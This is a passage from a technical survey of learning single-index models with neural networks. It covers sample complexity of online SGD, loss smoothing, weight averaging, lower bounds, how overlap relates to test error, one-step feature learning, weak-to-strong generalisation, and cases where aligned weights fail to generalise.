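Ben Arous and colleagues divide training into a search phase, which lasts until the overlap reaches some fixed positive constant, and a descent phase, in which the overlap climbs towards 1. They estimate that the descent takes order d samples for every information exponent. In the recursion, this count requires a step size of constant order, so for k ≥ 3 one has to raise δ again after the search.

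For k ≥ 3, the descent uses a share of the data of order 1/d^(k−2), which is negligible in high dimensions. For k = 2, the share shrinks only like 1/log d. If we restore the factor 1 − m² and apply the recursion to the quadratic target z² − 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the overlap takes 4.1 units of time to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 and another 2.5 to climb from 0.5 to 0.99. The search therefore takes about 60% of the data, although its share approaches 100% as d goes to infinity.

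The search phase is also less predictable than the descent. During the search, the random pushes along β* are as large as the overlap, so two runs with the same settings can leave this phase at quite different times. During the descent, the noise averages out and every run follows nearly the same curve.

Simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues in 3,000 dimensions, where a random overlap is about 0.018, show both effects. The researchers trained a neuron from four random starts on each of two link functions, using 300,000 samples per run for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. Most of the data in each run went into reaching a visible overlap, and the curves differed between runs. The researchers then repeated the experiment from warm starts, with an initial overlap of 0.5 and 1.5 million samples per run. Training converged rapidly for both links, and the four curves stayed close to the noise-free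 prediction.

Another simulation used the same inputs and hidden direction with the links z³, z² and z³ − 3z. The learning times differed greatly, although the first and last links differ only by 3z. All these runs used the same input dimension d, so they illustrate the two phases but cannot confirm that the search time grows as d^(k−1).

### Smoothing the loss

The bound of d^(k−1) applies to a particular algorithm, and later work has found ways around it. Damian, Nichani and colleagues keep the single pass over the data but change the loss. They use the correlation loss, 1 − y·f(x), which is low when the network's output is large and has the same sign as the label. For a neuron of fixed length, its average gradient points the same way as that of the squared error. They then replace the loss at w by its average over the points

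(w + λz)/√(1 + λ²),

where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. The parameter λ can be as large as d^(1/4), which is 10 in 10,000 dimensions. At that value, the points in the average make an angle of about 84 degrees with w, so the method looks far beyond the neighbourhood of the current weights.

For k = 3, the useful part of the loss is proportional to m³. Smoothing replaces m by m + λu, where u = z·β* is random, averages zero, and has a mean square of about 1/d. The average of (m + λu)³ is

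m³ + 3mλ²/d,

because the terms with odd powers of u cancel. The second term is linear in m, so its slope does not vanish when m is small. At m = 0.01 and λ = 10, the original term has a slope of 0.0003 and the new one a slope of 0.03. Dividing by the length √(1 + λ²) shrinks the signal by a factor of about λ³, but the noise shrinks by the same factor, so the signal is still about a hundred times stronger relative to the noise. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) describes the same effect in terms of frequencies: smoothing damps the rapidly varying parts of the loss, which leaves the lower-degree parts relatively stronger.

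Close to the start, a target with k = 3 therefore behaves like one with k = 1, and a target with k = 4 like one with k = 2. The advantage lasts until m reaches λ/√d, or 0.1 in this example. Above that the original term dominates, but the part of m's growth that takes the most samples is over. In total, Damian and colleagues' method needs about d^(k/2) samples for k ≥ 3.

| Information exponent k | Plain online descent | At d = 10,000 | With smoothing | At d = 10,000 |
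|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | d² | 100 million | d^1.5 | 1 million |
| 4 | d³ | 1 trillion | d² | 100 million |

The counts leave out constants and logarithms. In simulations for k = 3, 4 and 5, with dimensions from 256 to 8,192 and ten random seeds each, the number of samples needed to reach m² = 0.5 grew as a power of the dimension d, with an exponent close to k/2. This is a fairly direct test of the rate, since the dimension varied by a factor of 32. The runs started from an overlap of exactly 1/√d, and the method assumes that the learner knows g.

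Damian and colleagues also prove a lower bound for algorithms that receive only averages of the label times some function of the input. The bound corresponds to d^(k/2) samples, using the same heuristic to convert query error to sample size as the 2022 work on the first gradient step. An algorithm can beat this rate only by using the labels in another way. For example, Tsiolis and colleagues first take a large step on the second layer, which brings the squared label into the first-layer update. This lets them learn z³ − 3z in a single pass from about d samples, up to logarithms.

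### Averaging the weights

Smoothing requires an explicit change to the loss, which ordinary network training doesn't include. Wei, Damian and Lee (2026), in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, get a similar effect by adding noise to the weights and averaging them over time. Their method reuses the whole training set throughout, so it is not single-pass.

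In Langevin dynamics, the weight vector follows the gradient while random noise also moves it. Wei and colleagues make the gradient so weak compared with the noise that the vector moves almost freely over the sphere, and its overlap with β* stays around 1/√d throughout the run. But the gradient slightly biases this movement, and averaging the weights over a long time cancels the random part and leaves the bias. The bias is proportional to the gradient averaged over the whole sphere, which is also what smoothing computes when λ is very large. Averaging the weights works for odd k. For even k the averaged gradient carries no useful signal, so the method instead averages the matrices wwᵀ and takes the top eigenvector.

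The average recovers β* from about d^(k/2) samples, with the exponent rounded up to a whole number. For k = 3 that is d², no better than plain online descent. To avoid the rounding, Wei and colleagues run the averaging on d^(k/2) samples and then switch to online SGD. For odd k, the averaging gives an overlap of about d^(−1/4), or 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions. Starting from that overlap, online SGD needs no more than another d^(k/2) samples.

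This saving in data requires a lot of computation. For odd k, the theorem requires a simulated time of at least d^k/ε², where ε is the strength of the gradient and must be small. Damian and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that the noise in ordinary small-batch SGD would let it reach the d^(k/2) rate, given the right learning rate and batch size. Wei and colleagues repeated the conjecture in 2026, so whether practical training gets this benefit remains open.

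### Lower bounds for plain SGD

Ben Arous and colleagues proved their lower bound for a neuron that the algorithm rescales after every step, and for k ≥ 3 the bound requires small steps. If δ can be any constant, their argument rules out only sample sizes up to about d^(k/2). This left open the possibility that ordinary SGD, with larger steps and no rescaling, could succeed with fewer than about d^(k−1) samples.

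Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, closed much of this gap. They study two-layer networks with standard activations such as ReLU, trained on the correlation loss by unmodified SGD with one fresh example per step. For bounded link functions, they prove that the loss stays close to its initial value for about d^(k−1) steps when k ≥ 2, and about d steps when k = 1, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for learning rates up to about 1/√d. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, this limit is about 0.01, compared with about 0.000001 for the small-step analysis.

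Barzilai and Shamir's proof compares training to a random walk. Each update adds a multiple of a random input to the weights. If the average gradient is tiny, the multiples depend little on β*, and the weight vector drifts about equally in all directions. It grows longer, but its overlap with β* stays around 1/√d. Although the multiples depend on the inputs and the current weights, they show that the comparison still holds as long as no rare, very large gradient dominates the sum. Unlike the bounds based on averages with limited error, this argument works with SGD's actual noise.

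Barzilai and Shamir extend the result to deep networks, but under stronger conditions. The input dimension must be much larger than the width of the first layer, and the ratio between the largest and the typical gradients must not grow with d. They argue that the second condition is reasonable but don't prove it in general. None of these bounds covers methods that reuse data or transform the labels.

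### Starting with an overlap

Another way to avoid the search is to compute a good starting direction before training. A spectral start takes the top eigenvector of the matrix

Σ_i T(y_i) x_i x_iᵀ,

where T is a bounded function of the label. For Gaussian inputs, the expected matrix stretches all directions perpendicular to β* equally, and β* itself by a different amount whenever T(y) correlates with (x·β*)². If the stretch along β* is larger and there is enough data, the top eigenvector has a constant overlap with β*.

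Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, derive equations for the exact distribution of the weights after any fixed number of gradient descent steps from such a start, in the limit where n and d grow at a fixed ratio. If the start lies in a region around β* where the loss curves upwards in every direction, they also obtain the distribution of the point that descent converges to. Their worked example is z² without label noise. Each step uses the full training set, so the result does not lower the threshold for single-pass methods. The result covers only the descent phase, because a random start typically needs on the order of log n steps before the weights align, and the equations hold only for a number of steps that does not grow with n.

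### Two layers learning at once

*The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Dai and Bruna, November 2026) extends the recursion to networks with two hidden directions in sequence. The input consists of d patches with d numbers each. The first layer projects every patch onto one hidden direction and applies a nonlinear function. The second layer projects the d results onto another hidden direction and applies a nonlinear function again. Online SGD trains both layers together.

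Near the start, each layer's overlap grows at a rate proportional to the other's, because a misaligned second layer passes back almost no signal and a misaligned first layer supplies almost no useful input. The sum of the two overlaps therefore grows exponentially even if the nonlinear function has k = 1, as a single neuron's overlap does for k = 2. Dai and Bruna prove that about d(log d)² samples give weak recovery in both layers, as long as no single patch has much influence on the output.

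For higher exponents, online SGD did not learn in their simulations. The runs were of limited length, so we can't tell from them whether it would eventually learn with more steps. There is also a theoretical reason for concern, because the useful push at the start is smaller than the error in the Gaussian approximation the analysis relies on.

### Reading a flat curve

That difficulty applies to any early measurement of the overlap. For example, suppose the overlap with a k = 3 target in 10,000 dimensions would reach 0.5 after a hundred million samples. The recursion predicts that it rises only from 0.01 to about 0.02 in the first fifty million, a change no larger than the random fluctuations, and is still below 0.1 after ninety million. The test error is an even weaker early sign. For z³ − 3z, the part of the error that the neuron can remove falls by a fraction m³, which is 0.1% at an overlap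 of 0.1.

A flat curve also appears when the neuron will never learn, for example because its activation does not match the link function. When β* is known, a warm start at an overlap of 0.5 helps to distinguish this from a slow start. If the overlap then rises quickly to 1, as in the simulations with z³ − 3z, training on this loss can reach β*, and the difficulty is finding the direction from a random start. If the overlap stalls or falls, more data from a random start are unlikely to help.

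## Why should a larger overlap mean a smaller test error?

For a single neuron whose activation equals the link function g, the answer is in the formula behind the recursion for the overlap. Ben Arous and colleagues proved for Gaussian inputs that the test error is

2 Σ_j c_j² (1 − m^j) + noise variance,

where c_j is again the coefficient of h_j in g. At m = 1 only the noise is left, and for positive m a larger overlap always means a smaller error.

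How much a larger overlap reduces the test error depends on the degree of the link. For the link h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6 without label noise, the label has variance 1, so predicting zero for every input gives an error of 1. A neuron with overlap m = 0 has an error of 2, because its output varies as much as the label does and is unrelated to it. The error drops below 1 only when m³ exceeds 1/2, or m exceeds about 0.79. A neuron with an overlap of 0.5 has an error of 1.75, which is still worse than always predicting zero, even though reaching that overlap took almost all of the training data.

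### The least error that a learned projection allows

Much of that error comes from the size of the neuron's output, which is too large for a direction it knows only roughly. Suppose the network keeps w but can apply any function to the projection t = x·w. Ben Arous and colleagues also give the error for an activation that differs from g. If its Hermite coefficients are b_j, the error, leaving out noise, is

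Σ_j (c_j² − 2c_j b_j m^j + b_j²).

Each term is a quadratic in b_j with its minimum at b_j = c_j m^j. The best function of t therefore shrinks the degree-j piece of the link by a factor of m^j, and the remaining error is

Σ_j c_j² (1 − m^(2j)).

No function of t can do better, because x·β* also depends on a part of the input that is independent of t. *Robustly Learning Single-Index Models via Alignment Sharpness* (2024) uses the same idea in its algorithm, which at each iteration pairs the current direction with a link function fitted to the labels along that direction.

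| Overlap m | Angle | h₃ label, neuron with activation h₃ | h₃ label, best function of t | ReLU label, best function of t (share of label variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 2.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.75 | 0.98 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 1.31 | 0.88 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.98 | 0.74 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.54 | 0.47 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.06 | 0.06 | 3% |

Weak recovery alone reduces the test error very little when the link has a high degree. Raising the overlap from near zero to 0.5 removes less than 2% of the error for h₃ and about 0.4% for h₄. Weak recovery is useful because the overlap is then easy to increase further.

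Close to m = 1, both formulas reduce to the same approximation. The squared distance between w and β* is 2(1 − m), and the error is about

|w − β*|² · Σ_j j c_j².

The sum equals the average of g′(z)², so the steeper the link function, the more closely the learned direction has to match the hidden one. Removing 90% of the error requires an overlap of 0.983 for h₃ (an angle of 11 degrees) and 0.995 for h₁₀ (6 degrees). When a direction in d dimensions is estimated from n samples, the squared distance between the estimate and the true direction is typically of order d/n, so by the approximation the test error should also be of order d/n.

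For ReLU labels, the best linear predictor has an error of 0.09, or 27% of the label variance. A function of t alone can have a smaller error only if the overlap is above about 0.89. In the worked example of the first gradient step, four samples per dimension gave a direction with an overlap of 0.82. The best function of the projection onto that direction has an error of 0.14, which is worse than the best linear predictor's.

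However, a network can use more than one projection. If it also fits a linear function of the whole input, and has enough data to fit it well, the linear part of the link no longer contributes any error. The remaining error is the sum of c_j²(1 − m^(2j)) over degrees 2 and above, which is 0.054 at the same overlap. Even a modest overlap then brings the error below the linear floor.

### Refitting the second layer

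The second layer has to learn the best function of t from the data. Suppose that the first layer has turned every neuron towards β*, and that each neuron has its own bias b_i. Neuron i then outputs ReLU(t + b_i), which is a line with a bend at t = −b_i, and a weighted sum of many such outputs is a curve made of short straight pieces. Least squares chooses the second-layer weights that best fit this curve to the labels. This is a one-dimensional regression, so the number of samples it needs depends on the shape of g and on the noise, and hardly at all on d.

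The biases are essential because without them, ReLU neurons along β* and −β* could produce only combinations of t and |t|, neither of which correlates with t³ − 3t. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) therefore trains the first layer, draws the biases at random, and only then trains the second layer. Damian and colleagues do the same after their single first-layer step.

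The same reasoning explains Damian and colleagues' bound of about d²r + dr^p samples for a polynomial of degree p in r hidden directions. The first term is for finding the directions. After that, the hidden layer is still a random features model, but its weight vectors lie almost entirely in an r-dimensional space. Fixed features need about d^p samples to learn a degree-p polynomial in d dimensions, so in r dimensions they should need about r^p. The extra factor of d in the second term comes from using the same samples for both layers. Damian and colleagues believe that a more careful analysis would remove it, and they prove that r^p samples are enough for the second layer if those samples weren't used to train the first.

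For d = 10,000, r = 3 and p = 4, ignoring constants, fixed features need 10^16 samples. The bound for the trained network is about 3 × 10^8 samples, almost all of them used to learn the directions. The second layer needs only 81 new samples and a width of about 81 neurons.

Damian and colleagues compared the two approaches on a target in 10 dimensions with one hidden direction. Half of the target's variance came from a degree-2 Hermite term and half from a degree-4 term, and the label noise had variance 1. They trained networks of 100 and 1,000 neurons with ten random seeds each, and tuned the weight decay for each sample size. In theory, fixed features need about d² samples to learn the degree-2 term and d⁴ to learn the degree-4 term, so between those sample sizes their error should stall at 0.5. Random features and the neural tangent kernel both stalled there. The trained network's excess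 error fell steeply from 1 to nearly 0 without stopping at 0.5, even with 100 neurons.

That missing plateau supports the argument about refitting. The first layer learns the direction from the quadratic piece, and the second layer can then fit both pieces from the same samples. The experiment is much weaker evidence about how hard the direction is to find, because in 10 dimensions a random neuron already has an overlap of about 0.32.

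Their two-phase transfer test, described earlier, separates the two stages more cleanly. The researchers froze the first layer before retraining the output layer on the cubic target, so the quick success had to come from fitting a new function to a direction the network already had. Under the matching theorem, once the first phase has used about d²r samples, retraining needs only about r^p new samples, regardless of d. Their heuristic lower bound for a gradient method learning the cubic target from scratch is about d^1.5 samples.

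### Averaging over neurons after one large step

Refitting works best when the neurons are almost exactly aligned, but a network can also predict well with neurons that are less closely aligned. Ba and colleagues show how by analysing a single gradient step with step size η of order √N.

Such a step moves each neuron by an amount proportional to its second-layer weight a_i. Pick out the neurons for which a_i is close to some chosen value, and ignore sampling noise for the moment. Each of them now has a weight vector of about κβ* plus its random starting vector, with the same κ. Its output is σ(κz + ξ_i), where z = x·β* and ξ_i is the projection of the input onto the neuron's own starting vector. The starting vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the ξ_i behave like independent standard Gaussian variables. Averaging the outputs of many such neurons cancels this randomness and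 leaves a function of z alone:

E_ξ σ(κz + ξ).

The calculation is simplest for the error function erf, an S-shaped curve much like tanh. The average is then erf(κz/√3), which is exactly erf(z) when κ = √3. Each neuron then has an overlap of only √3/2, or 0.87. By the second error formula, one projection with that overlap would leave at least 28% of the variance of an erf label unexplained, but the average of many neurons leaves none.

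Averaging removes only the errors that differ from neuron to neuron. All the neurons moved along the same vector, Xᵀy/n, so they all share its sampling noise. That noise is responsible for the terms containing d/n in the theorem that Ba and colleagues prove. Let τ* be the smallest average squared gap between g(z) and E_ξ σ(κz + ξ) over all values of κ. For a bounded activation, a suitable small ridge penalty, new data for the second layer and a large enough ratio n/d, the test error is at most

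10τ* + C(√(τ* · d/n) + d/n),

for some constant C.

When the activation and the link are both erf, τ* is zero and the error is of order d/n. When both are tanh, τ* is small enough for the error to fall below the linear floor of about 0.027. Both results hold in the proportional regime, where random features cannot get below that floor.

The theorem doesn't specify how large n/d must be, but the second error formula gives a rough estimate. For erf labels without noise, the squared cosine between Xᵀy/n and β* is 1/(1 + 1.09 d/n), and the linear floor is 0.040. The best function of the input's projection onto Xᵀy/n has an error below this floor only when n/d exceeds about 14. A network that also uses linear information from the rest of the input could need fewer samples.

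Ba and colleagues note that the advantage depends on the activation and link matching in a way that makes τ* small. They also expect that learning a good representation will usually take more than one step, even for a single-index target.

### How the step size decides which functions the network can fit

If the step size stays constant as the network grows, the trained network's test error cannot fall below the linear floor. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied step sizes between constant and √N in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*. They set the step size η to about n^α, with α between 0 and 1/2, and analysed the matrix of hidden-layer outputs, which has a row for each new input and a column for each neuron.

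A scaling argument recovers their thresholds. The step shifts the input of neuron i's activation by about ηa_i t, where t is now the projection of x onto Xᵀy/n. Expanding the activation in powers of this shift gives a series of terms, and the degree-k term is a rank-one matrix with entries proportional to (ηa_i)^k t^k. Since a_i is about 1/√N and N grows in proportion to n, these entries have a size of about n^(k(α − 1/2)). The matrix has about n rows and n columns, so its one singular value is about n times as large. The singular values of the random outputs are of order √n. The degree-k term therefore stands out when

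1 + k(α − 1/2) > 1/2, which means α > (k − 1)/(2k).

| Range of α | Spikes in the hidden-layer outputs | Powers of t they carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 | t |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 2 | t, t² |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 3 | t, t², t³ |

The ranges narrow and approach 1/2. Moniri and colleagues prove that replacing the trained outputs with the untrained outputs plus these spikes does not change the limiting training or test error. In the first range the network learns no nonlinear part of the target, and in the second it learns quadratic parts. A simulation with η = n^0.29 produced two spikes, whose vectors followed t and t² across the inputs.

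A larger step lowers the error here because it lets the second layer use higher powers of t. The accuracy of the learned direction does not change, since the angle between Xᵀy/n and β* is the same in every row of the table. The transitions would be hard to tell apart in a network of realistic size. With n = 10,000 and constants ignored, the threshold exponents 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8 correspond to step sizes of 10, 22 and 32.

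At the top of the range, where η is of order √N, a finite number of powers no longer describes the outputs. Cui and colleagues calculate the test error there by modelling the trained first layer as a random matrix plus one spike of strength r, whose overlap with β* is γ. They derived their equations with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but their curves closely match simulations of real two-layer networks in 2,000 dimensions. With other quantities fixed, the error falls as γ rises, and even a spike of strength 0.2 gives clearly lower errors than random features.

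In one simulation, where both the activation and the link were tanh, the researchers plotted the network's average prediction at each value of x·β*. Without a gradient step, the plot was a straight line. After a step on 2.5 samples per dimension, which gives an overlap of about 0.84, it followed the tanh curve closely. Each point is an average over many inputs with the same projection, so the plot doesn't show how much individual predictions scatter around the curve, and that scatter also adds to the test error.

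Even a perfectly aligned spike can leave some error. In the simplest version of the model, all second-layer weights start out equal, so the step shifts every neuron by the same amount rt, where t is the projection onto the spike, scaled to length 1. The second layer then has essentially two functions of t to combine:

E_z σ(z + rt) and t · E_z[zσ(z + rt)].

With γ = 1 and the best ridge penalty, the error is at least that of the best combination of both functions and at most that of the best multiple of the first. For an erf network with an erf target and r = 1, the upper limit is 0.009, or 2% of the label variance. Tuning the step size so that r = √3 brings this limit to zero. A tanh network with a sine target generally has no such setting, but more variety among the neurons helps. If the second-layer weights start with V different values, the network generally has 2V functions to combine.

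### Training until the weights settle

These results describe one step followed by a refit. Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, study the other extreme, training until the distribution of the weights stops changing. They use gradient descent with added noise on a network so wide that a probability distribution describes its neurons. The amount of noise is called the temperature.

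The noise tends to spread the weights out evenly, but Shang and colleagues prove that, at low temperature, the final distribution still concentrates near the hidden direction, or near both β* and −β* if the link function makes the two indistinguishable. For Gaussian inputs and a well-specified link, the resulting test error is of order d/n, or Md/n for M hidden directions, and both rates are the best possible, all up to logarithmic factors. The distance formula also suggests the d/n rate, and Ba and colleagues obtained it for erf after one large step.

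### Starting from a direction learned in pretraining

If an overlap makes further learning easy, a model that already has one from earlier training should be able to learn even from poor labels. Theorists have used this idea to explain weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's outputs outperforms the weaker model. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) starts from the example of GPT-4, which outperformed GPT-2 on language benchmarks after fine-tuning on GPT-2's labels.

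In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) formalise this as a single-index model with an information exponent of at least 3. The supervisor is a neuron with the correct link function and an imperfect direction, whose overlap with β* is a positive constant. The student trains on a number of samples proportional to d, labelled by the supervisor. From a random start, the student fails even with the true labels, because the search phase needs far more data. The inputs vary more along one direction that partly agrees with β*, and pretraining gives the student a better start by finding that direction without labels.

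Within some fixed angle of β*, Yao and colleagues prove that the average gradient satisfies

gradient · (w − β*) ≥ μ|w − β*|² − φ|w − β*|,

where μ is a positive constant and φ bounds the error that the supervisor's labels introduce into the gradient. The first term pulls the student towards β*, and it dominates until the distance has shrunk to about φ/μ. The student therefore improves at first and then levels off. The angle that the proof guarantees is small, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees for three example activations, but in simulations the student succeeded from as far away as about 50 degrees.

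This inequality alone doesn't guarantee that a student will end up closer to β* than a supervisor that was closer at the start. The gradient is zero at the supervisor's own direction, because a student there would reproduce the labels perfectly. If that direction lies within the guaranteed angle, setting w equal to it shows that φ/μ is at least the supervisor's distance from β*. If it lies outside, a student that starts within the angle is already closer to β* than the supervisor. The inequality can therefore ensure that the student finishes closer than the supervisor only if pretraining has already put it closer.

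Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned hundreds of intermediate pretraining checkpoints from two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints did not surpass their supervisors but later ones did, and the transition was fairly sudden. This fits the idea that pretraining has to provide a good enough starting point, although the overlap can't be measured in these models because no β* is known for them.

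*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) examines what happens to directions the student already has while it learns a new one. Pretraining has aligned the student's weights with a direction that is hard to learn, and the teacher's labels carry information about an easier one. After a single gradient step on those labels, the weights have a non-vanishing overlap with the easy direction and remain aligned with the hard one.

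Awano and Suzuki follow many steps and assume less prior knowledge. Each task has its own hidden direction, and pretraining has identified only the s-dimensional subspace that contains it. For an even link function, the student aligns a constant fraction of the neurons for the target task using about s^1.5 samples, which depends on d only through logarithmic factors. It does this by drawing almost all of its inputs from that subspace and applying a nonlinear function to the weak model's outputs before training on them.

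They tested this with 1,024 input dimensions, a 128-dimensional subspace, a degree-4 link and two tasks whose hidden directions had an overlap of 0.3. After 10,000 steps on the weak model's labels, target-task neurons with a favourable start had reached an overlap of about 0.95 with the target direction. Neurons from the other task kept an overlap of almost 1 with their own direction. Ordinary fine-tuning, on true labels and inputs from the whole space, had not aligned the target-task neurons after 20 million steps, but it had turned neurons from the other task towards the target direction, with overlaps of about 0.8.

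These results concern directions, and a large overlap can still leave a large error. For a degree-4 link, a single projection with an overlap of 0.95 leaves at least 34% of the label variance unexplained, so good predictions would require averaging over neurons or further alignment. The second layer is a bigger problem, and Awano and Suzuki do not analyse its training. The weak model's labels contain no information about the other task, so refitting the second layer on them would push the weights of that task's neurons towards zero. Drawing new biases, as the standard procedure does, would also destroy the function those neurons had learned. The student could then lose its ability on the other task even though its first-layer weights still pointed in the right direction. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalising changes to the second layer, but they have not proved that this would work.

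## When do aligned weights fail to generalise?

The claim that alignment improves prediction has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, test error falls whenever the overlap with β* rises, so one clear counterexample refutes it. The weak form is only that a network whose neurons have aligned with β* can predict well, given a suitable activation, a well-fitted second layer and enough data. Most known failures count against the strong form or add a condition to the weak one.

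### Small steps leave the network linear

After one gradient step with a learning rate η of order 1, the top singular vector of the weight matrix can overlap strongly with the target direction β*. Ba and colleagues prove that the network still cannot beat the best linear predictor.

Their Theorem 5 extends Gaussian equivalence from random weights to trained ones. Split the activation σ(z) into its linear part μ₁z and a remainder with root-mean-square size μ₂. In the proportional limit, ridge regression on the trained neurons has the same test error as ridge regression on the features

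μ₁ w_i·x + μ₂ ζ_i,

where the ζ_i are standard Gaussian noise, independent of the input. For tanh, μ₁ is 0.61 and μ₂ is 0.17. The theorem holds after any fixed number of steps with η of order 1. It requires an odd activation and fresh data for fitting the second layer, because the trained weights depend on the sample that trained them.

The equivalence still holds after training because the neurons' weight vectors stay nearly perpendicular to one another and to β*. As with random features, the nonlinear parts of the neurons' outputs therefore contribute almost nothing to the prediction.

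Fact 6 follows quickly. Any predictor built on the equivalent features is a linear function of x plus noise that is independent of x. The nonlinear part of the target is uncorrelated with both, so its whole variance remains in the test error. For a tanh link this floor is 0.027, the same as for random features. (With a ReLU link, tanh neurons without biases face a second obstacle, because they can compute only odd functions and the nonlinear part of ReLU is even.)

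Alignment still helps. Theorem 7 shows that, at any fixed ridge penalty, the step lowers the limiting test error unless η, μ₁ or μ₁* is zero. This holds for every ratio of samples and neurons to dimensions, but the whole gain is in the linear part of the target. The equivalent model suggests that alignment helps because the step stretches the features along a direction partly aligned with β*. The second layer can then produce the right slope in that direction with smaller coefficients, so the ridge penalty shrinks that slope less.

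The gain disappears as the number of neurons per dimension grows, perhaps because a wide random network starts with a lower error. Bhandarkar and Hanin find something similar in very wide deep linear networks. With isotropic inputs, one step gives every layer a target-aligned spike but doesn't improve on well-tuned ridge regression.

In simulations with 512 dimensions, Ba and colleagues measured test errors close to the predicted ones. One run used ReLU neurons, which the theorem doesn't cover because they are not odd, and the predictions still held early in its 50 small steps. The equivalence can fail with longer training.

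The argument can be defended well, because the individual neurons have hardly aligned at all after a small step and so would not be expected to learn the nonlinear part. A step of order √N does move them, and it can bring the error below the floor when the activation suits the link function. The small-step result therefore limits the argument by showing that the top singular vector is too weak a measure of alignment for nonlinear targets.

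### An activation that does not match the link function

Individual neurons can also align well but predict badly. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the expected loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant, where m is the overlap. This loss arises, for instance, when the link function is (h₂ + h₄)/√2 and a single neuron has the activation (h₂ − h₄)/√2. As the overlap grows, the quadratic terms reduce the loss because their signs match, while the quartic terms increase it because their signs are opposite.

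Near a random start the m² term dominates, and online gradient descent finds the direction about as fast as for any target with information exponent 2. The slope of the loss, −2m + 4m³, reaches zero at m = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The neuron stops there, at 45 degrees to β*, and stays for a number of steps polynomial in d, so it achieves weak recovery but never strong recovery.

Without label noise, the test error in this instance is 2 − m² + m⁴, where m is the overlap. It is 2 for a random neuron, 1.75 at the stopping point and 2 for a perfectly aligned neuron. Predicting zero for every input would give an error of 1. Increasing the overlap beyond 0.71 makes the predictions worse, which refutes the strong form of the claim.

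A mismatch can also leave a large error after complete alignment. If the activation is h₂/√2 and the link function is unchanged, the error is 1.5 − m². Descent then takes the neuron to m = 1, where half of the label variance remains.

Other mismatches prevent alignment in the first place. If the quadratic pieces have opposite signs, the loss has a local minimum at m = 0, and the neuron does not reach a constant overlap in polynomial time. If a linear neuron is trained to fit the link z² − 1, the average loss doesn't depend on m, and the neuron wanders over the sphere.

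One natural remedy is to refit the function that the network applies to its projection. At overlap m₀, the best such function has Hermite coefficients c_j m₀^j, which have the same signs as the link's coefficients c_j. In the example, refitting at an overlap of 0.71 lowers the error from 1.75 to 0.84. It also removes the obstacle to further alignment, because with the refitted function every term in the loss falls as m grows. Descent can then continue to m = 1, where a second refit removes the remaining error. The weak form of the claim therefore holds if the network can adapt its function as well as its direction.

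### When training both layers loses the direction

Training the second layer alongside the first does not always supply that adaptation. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, study a very wide network that averages the outputs of its neurons and trains on a large fresh batch at every step. All second-layer weights start at the same positive value. In the limit, every neuron then has the same overlap m and the same second-layer weight a. The parts of the neurons perpendicular to β* average out, so the degree-j piece of the network's output has coefficient

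a · b_j · m^j,

where b_j is the activation's coefficient. Training succeeds if these products match the coefficients of the link.

In one example, the activation has coefficients 1, 1 and 1 on z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, while the link has 1, −2 and 1. The network's quadratic piece therefore has the wrong sign as long as a is positive. The overlap m rises quickly at first because the linear pieces agree. If the second-layer weights start large enough, a slow phase follows in which a grows and m shrinks. Their product am approaches 1, so the linear piece approaches its correct value. The quadratic piece is am², which fades as m shrinks because am stays close to 1.

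The network ends up as a linear predictor, which in this example leaves 14/15 of the label variance unexplained. Imai and colleagues call the process feature unlearning. During the slow phase, the overlap and the test error fall together, which is the opposite of what the strong form predicts.

In the example, the overlap should in theory decay as the inverse cube root of training time, so it halves each time the training time increases eightfold. In simulations of networks with 10,000 input dimensions and 500 or 1,000 neurons, the overlap also fell slowly while the second-layer weights grew. The theorem assumes that the overlap changes much faster than the second-layer weights, which Imai and colleagues support mainly with numerical solutions of their equations.

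The outcome also depends on the unusual choice to start all the second-layer weights at a positive value. Because the equations are symmetric, starting them all at a negative value would be equivalent to reversing the sign of the link's quadratic piece. The neurons would then turn towards −β*, the quadratic piece would have the right sign, and the condition for unlearning would no longer hold. The example therefore refutes the strong form of the claim, but it does not show that a network with second-layer weights of both signs would lose the direction.

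### Aligning too closely with the training sample

In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) asked whether stronger feature learning always improves the test accuracy of image classifiers. They controlled its strength by multiplying a network's output by a constant c and dividing the learning rate by c. When c is small, the weights have to move further before the output fits the labels, so the features change more.

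The researchers trained four convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50) on the image collections CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. Each collection has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They varied c and the learning rate together and ran each combination with three random seeds for 80 epochs (passes through the training data). They kept only combinations in which every run exceeded 99% training accuracy, so a failure to fit the training images cannot explain the differences in test accuracy.

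Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate value of the scale c in all four networks. With the best learning rate for each scale, one of them reached 53.57% on CIFAR-100 at the default, c = 1, and 59.76% at the best scale, c = 1/16. These figures are the highest test accuracies reached at any point during training, so they don't include any accuracy lost by training too long.

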